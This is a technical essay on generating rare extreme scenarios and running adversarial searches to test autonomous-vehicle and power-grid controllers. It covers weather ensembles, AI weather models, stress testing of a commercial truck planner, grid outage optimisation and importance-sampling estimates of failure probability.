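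The videos add information from outside the fleet's record, but Waymo's only evidence that the rare scenes are realistic is the scenes themselves. The announcement includes no measurements of their realism and no estimate of how often such events occur. Ordinary video can teach a network how an elephant looks to a camera, but the network has to generate lidar readings from what it learned in scenes recorded with Waymo's lidar, and hardly any of those contain an elephant. Waymo itself says that simulations converted from real dashcam footage are the most realistic. Waymo has driven tens of billions of miles in simulation, but Ding and colleagues point out that more runs reduce sampling error without reducing modelling error, which requires a better model.

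### A test with the worst storms withheld

Rainfall offers better evidence that a learned generator can go beyond its training data. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, built StormGen, a diffusion model that takes the first hours of a storm over south-east Texas and generates the rest. They trained it without the 96 storm segments whose combination of duration and peak intensity lay beyond a fixed boundary, including Hurricane Harvey, and then generated 32 continuations of each withheld storm. For a typical withheld storm, 34 percent of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak, and this share did not fall systematically as the storms became more extreme.

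For Harvey, StormGen started from a single hour of rain. Over the next 24 hours, the median of its 64 continuations was 268 mm across two watersheds north of central Houston, about 60 percent more than the 168 mm in the reference data. So StormGen can produce storms of the right kind that were absent from its training data, but it makes them too wet. Because it received the storm's real beginning and an instruction to generate an extreme storm, the test measures whether it can produce such storms on request. Tsao and colleagues rightly insist on treating its output as scenarios, not as extra years of record.

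A comparable test for a driving world model would leave a type of event, such as flooded streets, out of the training data and then compare the floods the model generates with sensor recordings of real ones. Waymo's announcement does not include such a test.

### Winters that could have happened

Physical simulations can produce extreme events without any recorded examples of them. In January 2014, south-east England had 30 percent more rain than in any other January for over a century, and earlier observations had not suggested this was possible. In response, *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate* (Thompson et al., 2017) presented a method called UNSEEN ("UNprecedented Simulated Extremes using ENsembles"), which uses ensembles, or large sets of simulations of the same period.

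1. Run a physics-based climate model many times with slightly different starting conditions. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, the runs soon diverge and produce different weather.
2. Draw thousands of samples from the simulated years, each as long as the real record, and check that the record's average, spread and skewness lie within the range of those samples.
3. Count how many simulated years are worse than the worst real one.

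If $k$ of $N$ simulated years exceed the record, the estimated annual probability of exceeding it is $k/N$. A simulation of 2,000 years will include about 20 once-in-a-century winters, which a 35-year record probably lacks.

UNSEEN therefore gives a probability as well as scenarios, if the model simulates the climate accurately. Step 2 checks that accuracy best for common weather. A model can match 35 real winters and still be wrong about a once-in-500-years winter, and running it more times repeats the error. A second, independently built model gives some protection.

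Hutchins and colleagues (2026), in *Unprecedented daily winter extremes for the UK energy sector*, apply the idea to electricity. The hardest days for the British grid are cold and calm, because heating raises demand while wind farms produce little. For each simulated day, the researchers use simple relationships to convert the weather into demand and wind power, and subtract one from the other:

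$$\text{demand net of wind} = D(\text{temperature}) - W(\text{wind speed})$$

A solar term would enter in the same way as the wind term. The method keeps the weather variables together, which matters because the danger depends on how often extremes coincide. Suppose that extreme cold and extreme calm each occur on one winter day in 100. If they are unrelated, they coincide about once in 110 winters, but if they always occur together, they coincide about once every winter. Britain lies somewhere in between. Hutchins and colleagues cite an earlier study that linked peak demand to high-pressure weather but found a modest recovery in wind power on the days of highest demand. An evaluator who combined the coldest day on record with the calmest would therefore exaggerate the danger. The earlier study covered only 1979 to 2013, however, and so included very few peak days. As *How to stop being surprised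 by unprecedented weather* explains, physical simulations keep variables consistent across space and time, while statistical weather generators rely more on fitted relationships.

The length of a shortage also matters, because a long one can drain storage that would cover a single bad day. *Multi-threshold time series analysis enables characterization of variable renewable energy droughts* (2024) identifies the winter of 1996/97, when wind and solar output was low across Europe, as particularly important for planning. Many planning models run only one weather year, often a calendar year, which cuts a winter shortage in two on 31 December. The paper recommends searching a long weather record for the worst shortage and always including the year containing it in the detailed model.

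Weather ensembles supply only part of a grid scenario. The Iberian blackout happened on an ordinary spring day, which a search for extreme weather would have missed. The evaluator also has to add relay settings, equipment faults and rapid changes in load.

### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Physical simulations take a lot of computing time. AI weather models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. They run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physical simulations, so they could generate enormous ensembles. But these ensembles would help find unprecedented extremes only if the models can predict weather more extreme than any they trained on.

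Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether the model FourCastNet could predict cyclones stronger than any in its training data. They removed every training sample containing a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above. Because this removed a quarter of the data, they also trained a control version with a quarter removed at random and the strong cyclones left in. They tested both versions, and a third trained on all the data, on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

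Cyclones are stronger when their central pressure is lower, and Category 5 here means below 970 hectopascals. The full version and the control predicted the storms fairly well, but the version trained without strong cyclones barely got below 980. When started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. It forecast ordinary global weather as well as the other versions did, so the problem did not show up in the usual scores. Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean basin harmed the forecasts less, which suggests that the network can learn about cyclones in one region from those in another.

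Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found the same weakness without altering any training data. They tested forecasts of local heat, cold and wind records set in 2018 and 2020. Most of the AI models they tested beat the leading physics-based model on average weather, but the physics-based model beat all of them on the records at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme values in the training data.

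Newer AI models forecast cyclones better. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, report that a model called FGN predicted cyclone positions better than the leading physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025, although it still underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model, trained partly on a database of historical cyclones, that also forecasts cyclone strength better than leading operational models. AI models therefore don't inevitably underestimate winds. But neither model was trained with strong cyclones withheld, so their success doesn't answer Sun and colleagues' question.

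In one encouraging case, an AI model predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well. Zhang and colleagues, citing *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, suggest that such predictions can succeed when similar extremes have occurred elsewhere. For now, evaluators can reasonably use AI ensembles to simulate known kinds of extremes in new places, but they should rely on physics-based models for weather stronger than any on record.

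### Building scenarios by hand

Experts can also write extreme scenarios directly. The Michigan researchers chose 14 driving skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. They defined each cut-in by the gap between the cars and their relative speed. The researchers used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to work out how hard people brake, and sorted the possible cases by the braking each one requires. They left out trivial cases and those in which no driver could avoid a crash, and tested most densely where the risk was highest.

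This spacing assumes that software which passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and that easy cases need fewer tests. But in two low-risk cases at a roundabout, the open-source driving software Autoware crashed in all six runs. It reached the merging point ahead of the other car, then braked almost to a standstill, and the other car hit it from behind. A risk scale based on how hard the car needs to brake doesn't account for crashes caused by the car's own braking.

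Another approach is to alter or recombine past events. Hurricane Fiona, for example, moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used an optimiser to find small changes to its starting conditions that would turn it towards the US east coast, as Hurricane Sandy had turned in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. It is plausible and useful for testing a coastal grid, but it has no estimated probability.

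Even simple alterations to recorded storms can help. In a flood experiment, Tsao and colleagues made eight altered copies of each of 12 recorded storms as stand-ins for StormGen's output. Adding these copies raised the share of withheld flood responses with a close match from 72 to 97 percent. With 39 recorded storms, the share was 98 percent without any copies. The experiment did not measure what StormGen itself would add, and because every storm had the same total rainfall, the gain concerns only timing and location.

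Recombination suits power grids. A scenario might combine a cold, calm week with the loss of a line to a neighbouring country and a sudden change in demand from a large computing site. Estimating the probability of the combination is much harder, because hazards share causes, such as the tornadoes in South Australia. Suppose three lines each fail in one hour out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one hour out of a billion. Now suppose a violent storm comes in one hour out of 10,000 and gives each line a separate 50% chance of failing. Storms alone would then cause a triple failure in one hour out of 80,000, which is 12,500 times as often as if the failures were independent.

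### Checking realism, dependence and coverage

| Source of extremes | Does it give a probability? | Realism | Joint dependence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated human error | Yes, if the causes are right | Predict near-miss gaps and impact speeds | Check whether lapses cluster, for instance at night | Predict crash types left out of the tuning |
| Learned generators | Not once a user steers them | Compare with withheld extremes | Compare pairs of variables in the tail | Count withheld events with a close match |
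| Physical ensembles | Yes, if the model's climate is right | Compare with samples as long as the record | Check how often extremes coincide | Look for every weather pattern behind past extremes |
| Expert construction | Not by itself | Run the case through a physical model | Look for shared causes | Compare with incidents the experts did not use |

Average scores are a poor check of realism, since FourCastNet was accurate globally but failed on strong cyclones. Physical laws provide a stricter check. In a real cyclone, the wind around the centre nearly balances the pressure difference that drives it. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's cyclones broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, even when it had trained on all the data.

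Dependence needs its own test, because a generator can produce the right number of cold days and calm days but pair them wrongly. One measure is the share of extremely cold days that are also extremely calm:

$$\chi = P(\text{calmest 1\%} \mid \text{coldest 1\%})$$

Here $\chi$ is the fraction of the coldest 1 percent of days that are also among the calmest 1 percent. If temperature and wind were unrelated, it would be 0.01. In 35 winters of 90 days, about 32 days fall in the coldest 1 percent. If 8 of them are also among the calmest, $\chi$ is 0.25, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.13 to 0.42. The real range is wider because cold days come in spells, so they are not independent observations. A generator whose $\chi$ is wrong by a factor of two could therefore still pass a comparison with the record.

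Coverage is the share of severe real events $r_1, \dots, r_m$ for which the generated set $G$ contains a close match:

$$C = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\min_{x \in G} d(x, r_j) \le \varepsilon\right]$$

Here $d$ measures how different two events are, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference that still counts as a match. For the most severe 2 percent of storms, StormGen's coverage was 45 percent, compared with 33 percent for an equally large set of real storms and 3 percent for one made by moving real storms to new locations. The uncertainty ranges for StormGen and the real storms overlap, so StormGen did about as well as a real record of that size, although it trained on only 268 storms. Its storms were about as far from the nearest training example as new real storms were, so it did not achieve this coverage by copying.

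A generator that made every storm enormous could also score well on severe storms, and StormGen leans towards long, wet ones. Zhang and colleagues guarded against a similar bias by also judging the forecasts on events that the models had predicted would break records. Evaluators of a generator can likewise check what share of its extreme events resemble real ones.

The result also depends on which properties $d$ compares. For voltage dips, a $d$ that compares only depth and duration would ignore the rapid repetition that mattered in South Australia.

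## Searching for scenarios that break a controller

An extreme scenario from a generator can be hard for controllers in general and still miss the particular weakness of the one under test. Adversarial search aims at that weakness. An optimiser runs the controller in simulation, measures how close it came to failing, and changes the scenario to bring it closer. Since violent enough disturbances can make any simulated car crash, the useful target is the likeliest failure:

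$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in F}\; p(x)$$

The optimiser doesn't know where the failure region $F$ lies, and a string of runs that merely end without a crash gives it no direction. It needs a cost that falls gradually as the danger grows, such as the smallest gap between the two cars, $c(x)$. Corso and colleagues give a cost that changes once a failure turns up:

$$c'(x) = \begin{cases} c(x) & \text{if the controller passes} \\ -p(x) & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

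Every failure scores below zero and every pass above it, so the optimiser first searches for any failure, then for likelier ones. It may then use the rest of its budget refining the first failure it found. An alternative objective, $c(x) - \lambda p(x)$, includes likelihood from the start, but the evaluator has to choose the weight $\lambda$.

### Learning which disturbances cause a crash

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Here the actions are disturbances, and the program picks a new one at each time step while the controller runs. One early use was testing a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions, according to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which applies the method to maritime systems.

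When the disturbances are sensor errors, the total reward for one run is roughly

$$R = \sum_t \log p(a_t) \;-\; \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car crashes} \\ \alpha + c\,d_{\min} & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_t$ is the error added at step $t$, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between the cars, and $\alpha$ and $c$ are penalties that the evaluator sets. If the errors at different steps are independent, the sum equals $\log p(x)$. A crash is then penalized only for how improbable its errors are, so the highest-scoring run is the most likely crash, provided $\alpha$ is large enough. If $\alpha$ is too small, the program scores higher by adding ordinary noise and taking the penalty for not causing a crash.

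Reinforcement learning usually converges on the single kind of failure that gives the highest reward. Delecki and colleagues' diffusion-based failure sampling is meant to learn all kinds of failure in proportion to their probability. It trains a diffusion model to produce disturbances that leave the controller with a requested safety margin.

1. Draw disturbances from $p$, simulate each one, record the margin, and train the model on the results.
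2. Request new disturbances with margins between the current threshold and outright failure.
3. Simulate them, and lower the threshold so that only the most dangerous 30 or 50 percent fall below it.
4. Retrain the model on the dangerous runs collected so far, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

A high failure rate is a poor sign of a thorough search, as the simulated moon lander described earlier shows. Delecki and colleagues gave each of the two search methods 100,000 runs and compared the failures it found with true ones from the long random runs. Stress testing made the lander fail in 91 percent of its final runs, but those failures resembled only 3 percent of the true ones. Diffusion sampling made it fail in 67 percent and matched 88 percent of the true failures. On an autopilot that keeps F-16 fighter jets from hitting the ground, where a scenario consists of 1,200 numbers,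 stress testing matched 0.2 percent of the true failures and diffusion sampling matched 98 percent.

Simpler samplers can also misrepresent how common each kind of failure is. The cross-entropy method repeatedly refits a bell curve, or a blend of a few, to the most dangerous runs so far. In one of the driving scenarios in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), it produced too few failures of two common kinds and far too many of a rare kind that lay between them. A diffusion model can fit more complicated distributions, and up to 21 percent of its samples led to collisions.

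### The test on a commercial truck planner

Nearly all of this work used simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) applied both methods to the planner of a commercial driverless truck. Torc Robotics, a truck developer, supported the study and employs three of its authors.

In the main scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and its standard deviation grows with distance:

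$$\sigma_x = 0.02\,x + 1, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625\,y + 0.2$$

Here $x$ is the distance along the road and $y$ the distance to the side, both in metres. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the typical error along the road is 2 metres. Warner and colleagues treat these figures as a requirement, not a description of the truck's real sensors, which would be expensive to characterise. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

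That argument has a gap, because the noise model draws an independent error at every step, whereas a real sensor can be wrong in the same direction for several seconds. Under the model, an error of one standard deviation to the left at each of 100 steps is $e^{-50}$ times as probable as no error at all, but a slightly misaligned sensor could produce such a run routinely. A sensor could therefore meet the requirement at every instant and still be more dangerous than the modeled one.

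| | Random noise | Stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Test runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the noise | not comparable | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing time for the test runs | 26.2 hours | 5.5 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Computing cost per collision | none found | $0.023 | $0.518 |

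The zero in the first column is a good result for the planner, because the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula, crashed in 40.1 percent of runs with random noise.

The costs per collision leave out training. At the study's price of $1.20 an hour, training and testing cost about $17 for stress testing and $20 for diffusion sampling, while the random runs cost $31 and found nothing. A company that builds trucks can easily afford this. The number of runs was a tighter limit, because the simulation software capped the total time. Diffusion sampling got only 1,000 training runs here, compared with 100,000 on the moon lander, which may partly explain its low failure rate.

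Stress testing is meant to find likely failures, but its noise was much less likely than that of diffusion sampling. The log-likelihoods differed by 1,380, which, taken at face value, is a factor of about $10^{599}$. Some of the gap may come from timing, since a run that crashes later adds more terms to the sum. Even so, stress testing evidently made crashes reliable by using much less likely noise. Diffusion sampling found failures whose noise was about as probable as ordinary random noise.

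### One pattern, and nine collisions

The stress-testing crashes were also very similar. Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a data set, to 300 of them. The sideways errors followed almost the same course every time, and a push to the left made the truck misjudge the cut-in. Errors along the road varied more and fell into three clusters. The program had also learned to push the apparent position to the right before the collision, although this push did not contribute to the collision.

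Engineers looking for the cause of a fault may welcome this repetition. Replaying the average error pattern of each cluster caused a collision in every scenario tried. When the researchers moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or farther away, the trained program still crashed the truck in all 100 runs. For an evaluator, though, some 284 collisions that share one pattern count as about one finding. The researchers also say that diffusion sampling produces more varied failures. The moon lander results make that plausible, but nine collisions are few to judge by, and the pattern analysis covered only the stress-testing crashes.

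Warner and colleagues judged four of the nine collisions unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake at more than 7 m/s², beyond its physical limit. They blamed the planner for the other five. This rule may excuse some crashes that the planner caused. Stopping in a gap $d$ at closing speed $v$ requires braking at $v^2/2d$, so a truck closing at 10 m/s would have to exceed its limit once the gap shrinks to about 7 metres, whether the other driver cut in that close or the truck braked too late. On average, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. Before calling a crash unavoidable, an evaluator should check that no truck could have avoided it from the moment the cut-in became visible.

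### Why 94.6 percent is not a failure rate

The 94.6 and 3.1 percent crash rates come from runs in which a program chose the sensor errors to cause a crash, so they don't estimate how often the truck would crash on a road. They mostly measure how well the program searches, as the tuning runs for stress testing show. Those runs used the same planner but varied the learning rate, which sets how strongly the program adjusts after each batch of experience. At two middling values, 96 percent of runs crashed, compared with 3 percent at a lower value and at a higher one.

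Every run also contained a cut-in, but a truck on a motorway spends most of its time without one. Estimating how often the failures found by the search occur under $p$ requires correcting for how much more often the search draws them than $p$ does. Importance sampling provides this correction.

Only the random runs bound a probability directly. With no collisions in 2,000 runs, the zero-failure bound gives 95 percent confidence that at most 0.15 percent of such cut-ins end in a collision. That figure holds for this scenario, noise model and simulator. Warner and colleagues did not examine how well the simulator matches a real truck.

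### Attacks by other vehicles

Sensor errors test how the controller copes with bad information, but most adversarial generators for driving instead change what other road users do. They can easily make a car swerve into the test vehicle without warning, so they differ mainly in what they hold fixed to keep the attack realistic. Tighter restrictions make the scenario more realistic but weaken the attack, a trade-off that *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) finds throughout this research.

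Gradient-based attacks calculate how small changes in another car's steering and acceleration would affect the outcome, then adjust both in the most harmful direction. This needs a simulator whose equations the program can differentiate. *SAGA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) moves each attacking car with the kinematic bicycle model, a simple description of how a steered vehicle can move, so no car can slide sideways or turn on the spot. Its success rate was 25 percent higher than that of a search without gradients but only 2 percent higher than that of KING, an earlier gradient method, so most of the benefit seems to come from using gradients at all.

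A learned traffic model can impose realism more loosely. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), a diffusion model trained on driving data steers one chosen adversary towards danger while an independent planner drives the test car and reacts. The other vehicles follow a standard car-following rule, and pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements.

Language models have made it easier to invent new threats. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* presents ScenGE, a system by Liu, Guo and colleagues that starts from a sentence describing harmless traffic. A language model draws on 27 driving regulations, 100 licence-test questions and 14 known types of pre-crash situation to write a dangerous manoeuvre for one road user. An optimiser then adjusts four background vehicles so that they crowd the test car and block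 its view, with a penalty on jerky motion. Averaged over three learned driving controllers, 82 percent of the scenarios ended in a collision. The paper's headline gain of 32 percentage points is over the average of five earlier methods, and the gain over the best of them, which reached 75 percent, is 7 points. In the final test, the background vehicles follow a fixed script, so they don't respond if the test car does something unexpected.

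Unlike ScenGE, which breaks traffic rules on purpose, *KG-ASG* (2026) is designed to preserve them. It starts from recorded traffic, identifies which type of collision is plausible there and which vehicles would be involved, and then generates their paths.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the strictest condition, that the test car must have a legitimate way to escape. Some generators optimise the attacker and the test car's response together. The program can then keep the test car safe by moving the attacker away, which cancels the attack, or make the attacker chase the escaping car until a cut-in becomes a ramming. Zeng and colleagues instead compute the attack against a car that does not react, hold that attack fixed, and then search for a response that starts only once the attack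 is visible. A language model drafts the scenario as a formal specification, but ordinary software checks the draft and tests whether the result satisfies it. The method produced valid scenarios for 11 of the 16 pre-crash types that the public data could express.

A crash in such a scenario is much more informative than one in an arbitrary attack, because there was a known way to avoid it, but we still don't know how often such a scenario would occur.

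### The most damaging set of line outages

On a grid, the attacker's move is to disconnect up to $k$ lines, and the operator then limits the damage. Engineers write this as a two-level optimisation:

$$\max_{x \in X_k} \eta(x), \qquad \eta(x) = \min_{y}\ \text{load shed}(x, y)$$

Here $x$ lists the lines that are out, $X_k$ contains every possible set of up to $k$ lines, and $y$ is the operator's response, such as changing the output of power stations. Load shed is the demand the operator has to cut off. The inner problem minimizes load shed over the responses to a given set of outages, and the outer problem maximizes that minimum over the sets of outages.

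The number of possible sets of outages makes this search hard. *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids* (Cho, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard 118-bus model grid with 186 lines. Even if the attacker can choose from only 15 of them, there are 3,003 ways to remove five. At 24 seconds each, checking them all takes 20 hours for a single pattern of demand. Checking every set of five from all 186 lines would take more than 1,300 years.

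Cho and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict $\eta(x)$ and combined it with simplified power-flow equations that rule out physically impossible answers. The search then took about 13 seconds. The outages it chose caused on average 3.7 percent less damage than the true worst set, and at most 18.6 percent less. The search was less reliable when the attacker could also use lines that were scarce in the training data, with the average shortfall rising to 11.2 percent and the largest to 37.4 percent. The 15 lines also came from a ranking of three-line outages at one level of demand, so the search may have excluded lines that matter only under other conditions.

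Simplified physics can also hide dangers. Many studies use the DC approximation, which fixes every voltage and ignores reactive power, so it cannot reproduce an overvoltage cascade like Iberia's. *Vulnerability Analysis Evaluating Bilevel Optimal Power Flow Approaches for Multiple Load Cases* (Tönges, Braun and Härtel, 2025) compared the approximation with a more accurate model on a high-voltage test grid and found that it missed more than 15 percent of the critical combinations entirely. Which combinations were critical also depended on the pattern of demand and generation, so testing one snapshot of the grid is not enough.

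These searches find the worst case without considering its probability. Sundar, Coffrin and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic N-k Failure-Identification for Power Systems*, instead maximise the damage multiplied by the probability of the outages. In logarithms, the objective becomes

$$\sum_{\text{lines out}} \log p_i + \log \eta(x)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that line $i$ fails. Suppose that three lines which each fail with probability 1 in 1,000 would cost 900 MW, and three others with probability 1 in 100 would cost 100 MW. The second set scores 111 times higher, although it does a ninth of the damage. Multiplying the probabilities assumes independent failures. Sundar and colleagues defend this for failures within a given storm, once its path and strength are fixed, so an evaluator would repeat the search for each storm. *Credible Interdiction for Transmission Systems* (2019)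 takes a cruder approach that needs no probabilities, and restricts the attacker to lines that are close together on the map or in the network.

The two-level search does not yet test a particular controller, because its inner problem assumes an operator who always finds the best response. A real controller with the same options can only do as well or worse, so the search gives a lower bound on the damage. To test a particular controller, the evaluator has to replace the inner minimisation with a simulation of what that controller does. The usual formulations also leave out the minutes after the outage, when relays may trip further lines, so other engineers look for cascades by random search.

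### Grid controllers against an opponent

Entrants in the Learning to Run a Power Network contests submit a program that controls a simulated grid for days at a time by switching lines, rearranging connections at substations and adjusting generators. The 2019 contest used a grid with 20 lines, and a learned controller won, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). In 2020 the organisers added an opponent that disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times, as *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes.

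*Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) set out three aims for the opponent in the 2021 contest. It should not be so aggressive that the contest no longer resembles real operation, it should be equally aggressive towards every entrant, and it should be unpredictable, so that controllers can't adapt to its pattern of attacks. Attacks came at random times, about once a day on average.

Training against an opponent seems to help. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) compared leading controllers from two contests, one with an opponent that attacked and one without. Controllers trained against attacks did better in both contests, while a leading controller from the contest without attacks lost much of its score when it faced them. But different teams built the controllers, so they differed in more than their training.

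Learned controllers have performed poorly in recent tests on the 118-bus grid. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, measured how long controllers kept the grid running during a simulated week in which the opponent could attack three regions at once. A standard learned controller lasted 9 hours on average. Their own controller, which adds a network that predicts overloads, lasted 36 hours. A specialised program adapted from the winner of the 2023 contest lasted 60 hours, still well under half the week. The test covered only five weeks, so these averages are rough. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, also found that reinforcement learning was insufficient without hand-written rules.

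A top-five entry in the 2026 contest does much better without a learned decision rule. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, built a controller that uses power-flow equations to propose actions and simulates each for the next ten minutes before choosing. It completed 189 of 208 simulated weeks in the contest's final test. They tried learned components in three places, but none brought a detectable gain, and a learned policy that chose actions directly got worse with training.

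Part of this success comes from a loophole. The opponent cancels an attack in a region if any of the lines it may attack there is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each region. In their own tests, over 764 simulated weeks, the effect was large:

| Controller | Weeks completed | Attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 | 62 |
| The same, without deliberately opening lines | 679 | 2,378 |
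| Takes no action | 152 | 1,226 |
| Only reconnects lines | 92 | 3,513 |

The trick prevented 97 percent of attacks but added only 27 completed weeks, so the controller evidently copes with most attacks anyway. The bottom rows show how much the rule distorts the contest. Reconnecting a line after an outage is normally sensible, but here it did worse than taking no action because each reconnection exposed the region to a new attack. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that the trick depends on the rule, and that an attacker free to choose another line could exploit the missing one. A storm could also hit a region that already had a line out.

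The opponent had become predictable in the way the organisers wanted to avoid in 2021. It also follows a fixed random rule and never learns which attacks hurt a particular controller, so it is a much weaker search than adaptive stress testing. Krame Kadurha and colleagues suggest replacing it with attackers that adapt.

### Choices that decide what a search can find

A search can find only failures that its adversary can cause. The adversary in the truck study could change only perceived positions, so the search could not have found a planner that mishandles a flooded road. None of the driving searches above includes the remote staff whose backlog stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco. Before running a search, an evaluator should write down which past failures the search could have reproduced.

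The limits on which scenarios count as plausible also need careful thought. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) complain in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that many test methods generate situations no vehicle could handle and then reject the controller for failing. Requiring every scenario to have an escape route, as Zeng and colleagues do, prevents this. Requiring all other drivers to obey the law prevents it too, but also excludes the drunk and distracted drivers the car will meet. Where a probability model exists, reporting how unlikely each failure is is usually better than excluding the unlikely ones.

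A search rarely finds a variety of failures without extra effort. Tönges and colleagues exclude each combination of outages once they have found it, then solve the problem again. For driving, an evaluator can reward disturbances that differ from earlier ones, or have the fault repaired and repeat the search on the new version. In both domains, the number of distinct causes is more informative than the number of failures found.

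Most searches stop when the budget runs out, and finding no failures by then proves little. Delecki and colleagues ran stress testing on the F-16 autopilot five times with different random seeds. On average, 41 percent of a search's final runs ended in failure, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. A spread that wide means some searches produced failures in nearly all their final runs and others in almost none, despite having the same budget. An evaluator who ran only one search and found almost no failures might have passed the autopilot.

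The zero-failure bound also doesn't apply to a search that finds no failures, because the bound assumes independent draws from $p$, and each step of a search depends on the last. Evaluators who want a bound should set aside part of the budget for plain random runs, as the truck study did. Covering the whole space is infeasible. The junction scenario with 96 numbers has about $8 \times 10^{28}$ regions even if each number is only split into high and low.

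A controller that passes the hardest cases can still fail easier ones. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving programs and found that most could pass a difficult test but fail a milder version of it. Autoware's crashes in low-risk cases at the roundabout fit this pattern. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading tests evenly over the possible scenarios when the hardest ones reveal no failures.

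When a search finds no failures, an evaluator can test the search by deliberately adding a fault to the controller, such as delayed braking in one kind of cut-in, and running the same search again with the same budget. If the search finds the added fault, the original result counts as evidence against faults of about that size and kind; otherwise, the original result is not evidence either way.

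## Estimating failure probability by importance sampling

Importance sampling can use deliberately dangerous runs, like those in the truck study, to estimate how often failures occur in real use. The evaluator draws scenarios from a distribution $q$ that makes failure common, then weights each failure by how likely it is under the natural distribution $p$ relative to $q$.

### The estimator and its variance

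The failure probability $P$ is the integral of $p$ over the failure region $F$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves it unchanged:

$$P = \int_F p(x)\,dx = \int_F \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx$$

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from $q$, in which a pass counts as zero and a failure counts as its weight, $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$. The evaluator therefore runs $n$ scenarios from $q$ and computes

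$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \in F]$$

A crash that $q$ produces a thousand times as often as $p$ counts as a thousandth of a crash. The expected value of $\hat P$ is $P$, provided $q$ gives some probability to every failure that $p$ can produce. The evaluator also has to be able to calculate $q(x)$ for each scenario, because the weight $p(x)/q(x)$ divides by it. A generator that produces crashes without their probabilities is therefore not enough.

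The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\int_F \frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx - P^2\right)$$

The integral becomes very large if $q$ is much smaller than $p$ in some part of the failure region. In theory, the best choice of $q$ is $p$ restricted to the failure region. Every run then fails with the same weight, $P$, and the variance is zero. Evaluators can't use this distribution directly because $P$ is the number they want to estimate, but in practice they try to approximate it.

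### A failure four standard deviations out

Suppose a single disturbance follows a standard normal distribution, and the controller fails when the disturbance exceeds 4. The failure probability $P$ is then 3.17 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling needs about $100/P$ runs, or 3.2 million, to estimate $P$ with a relative error of 10 percent.

If the evaluator instead draws from a bell curve of the same width centred at 4, about half the runs fail. A failure at $x$ has the weight $e^{8-4x}$, which is 0.00034 at $x = 4$ and 0.000006 at $x = 5$. The integral in the variance formula equals $e^{16}$ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 8. That is about $5.5P^2$, so the variance per run is about $4.5P^2$, and about 450 runs give a relative error of 10 percent.

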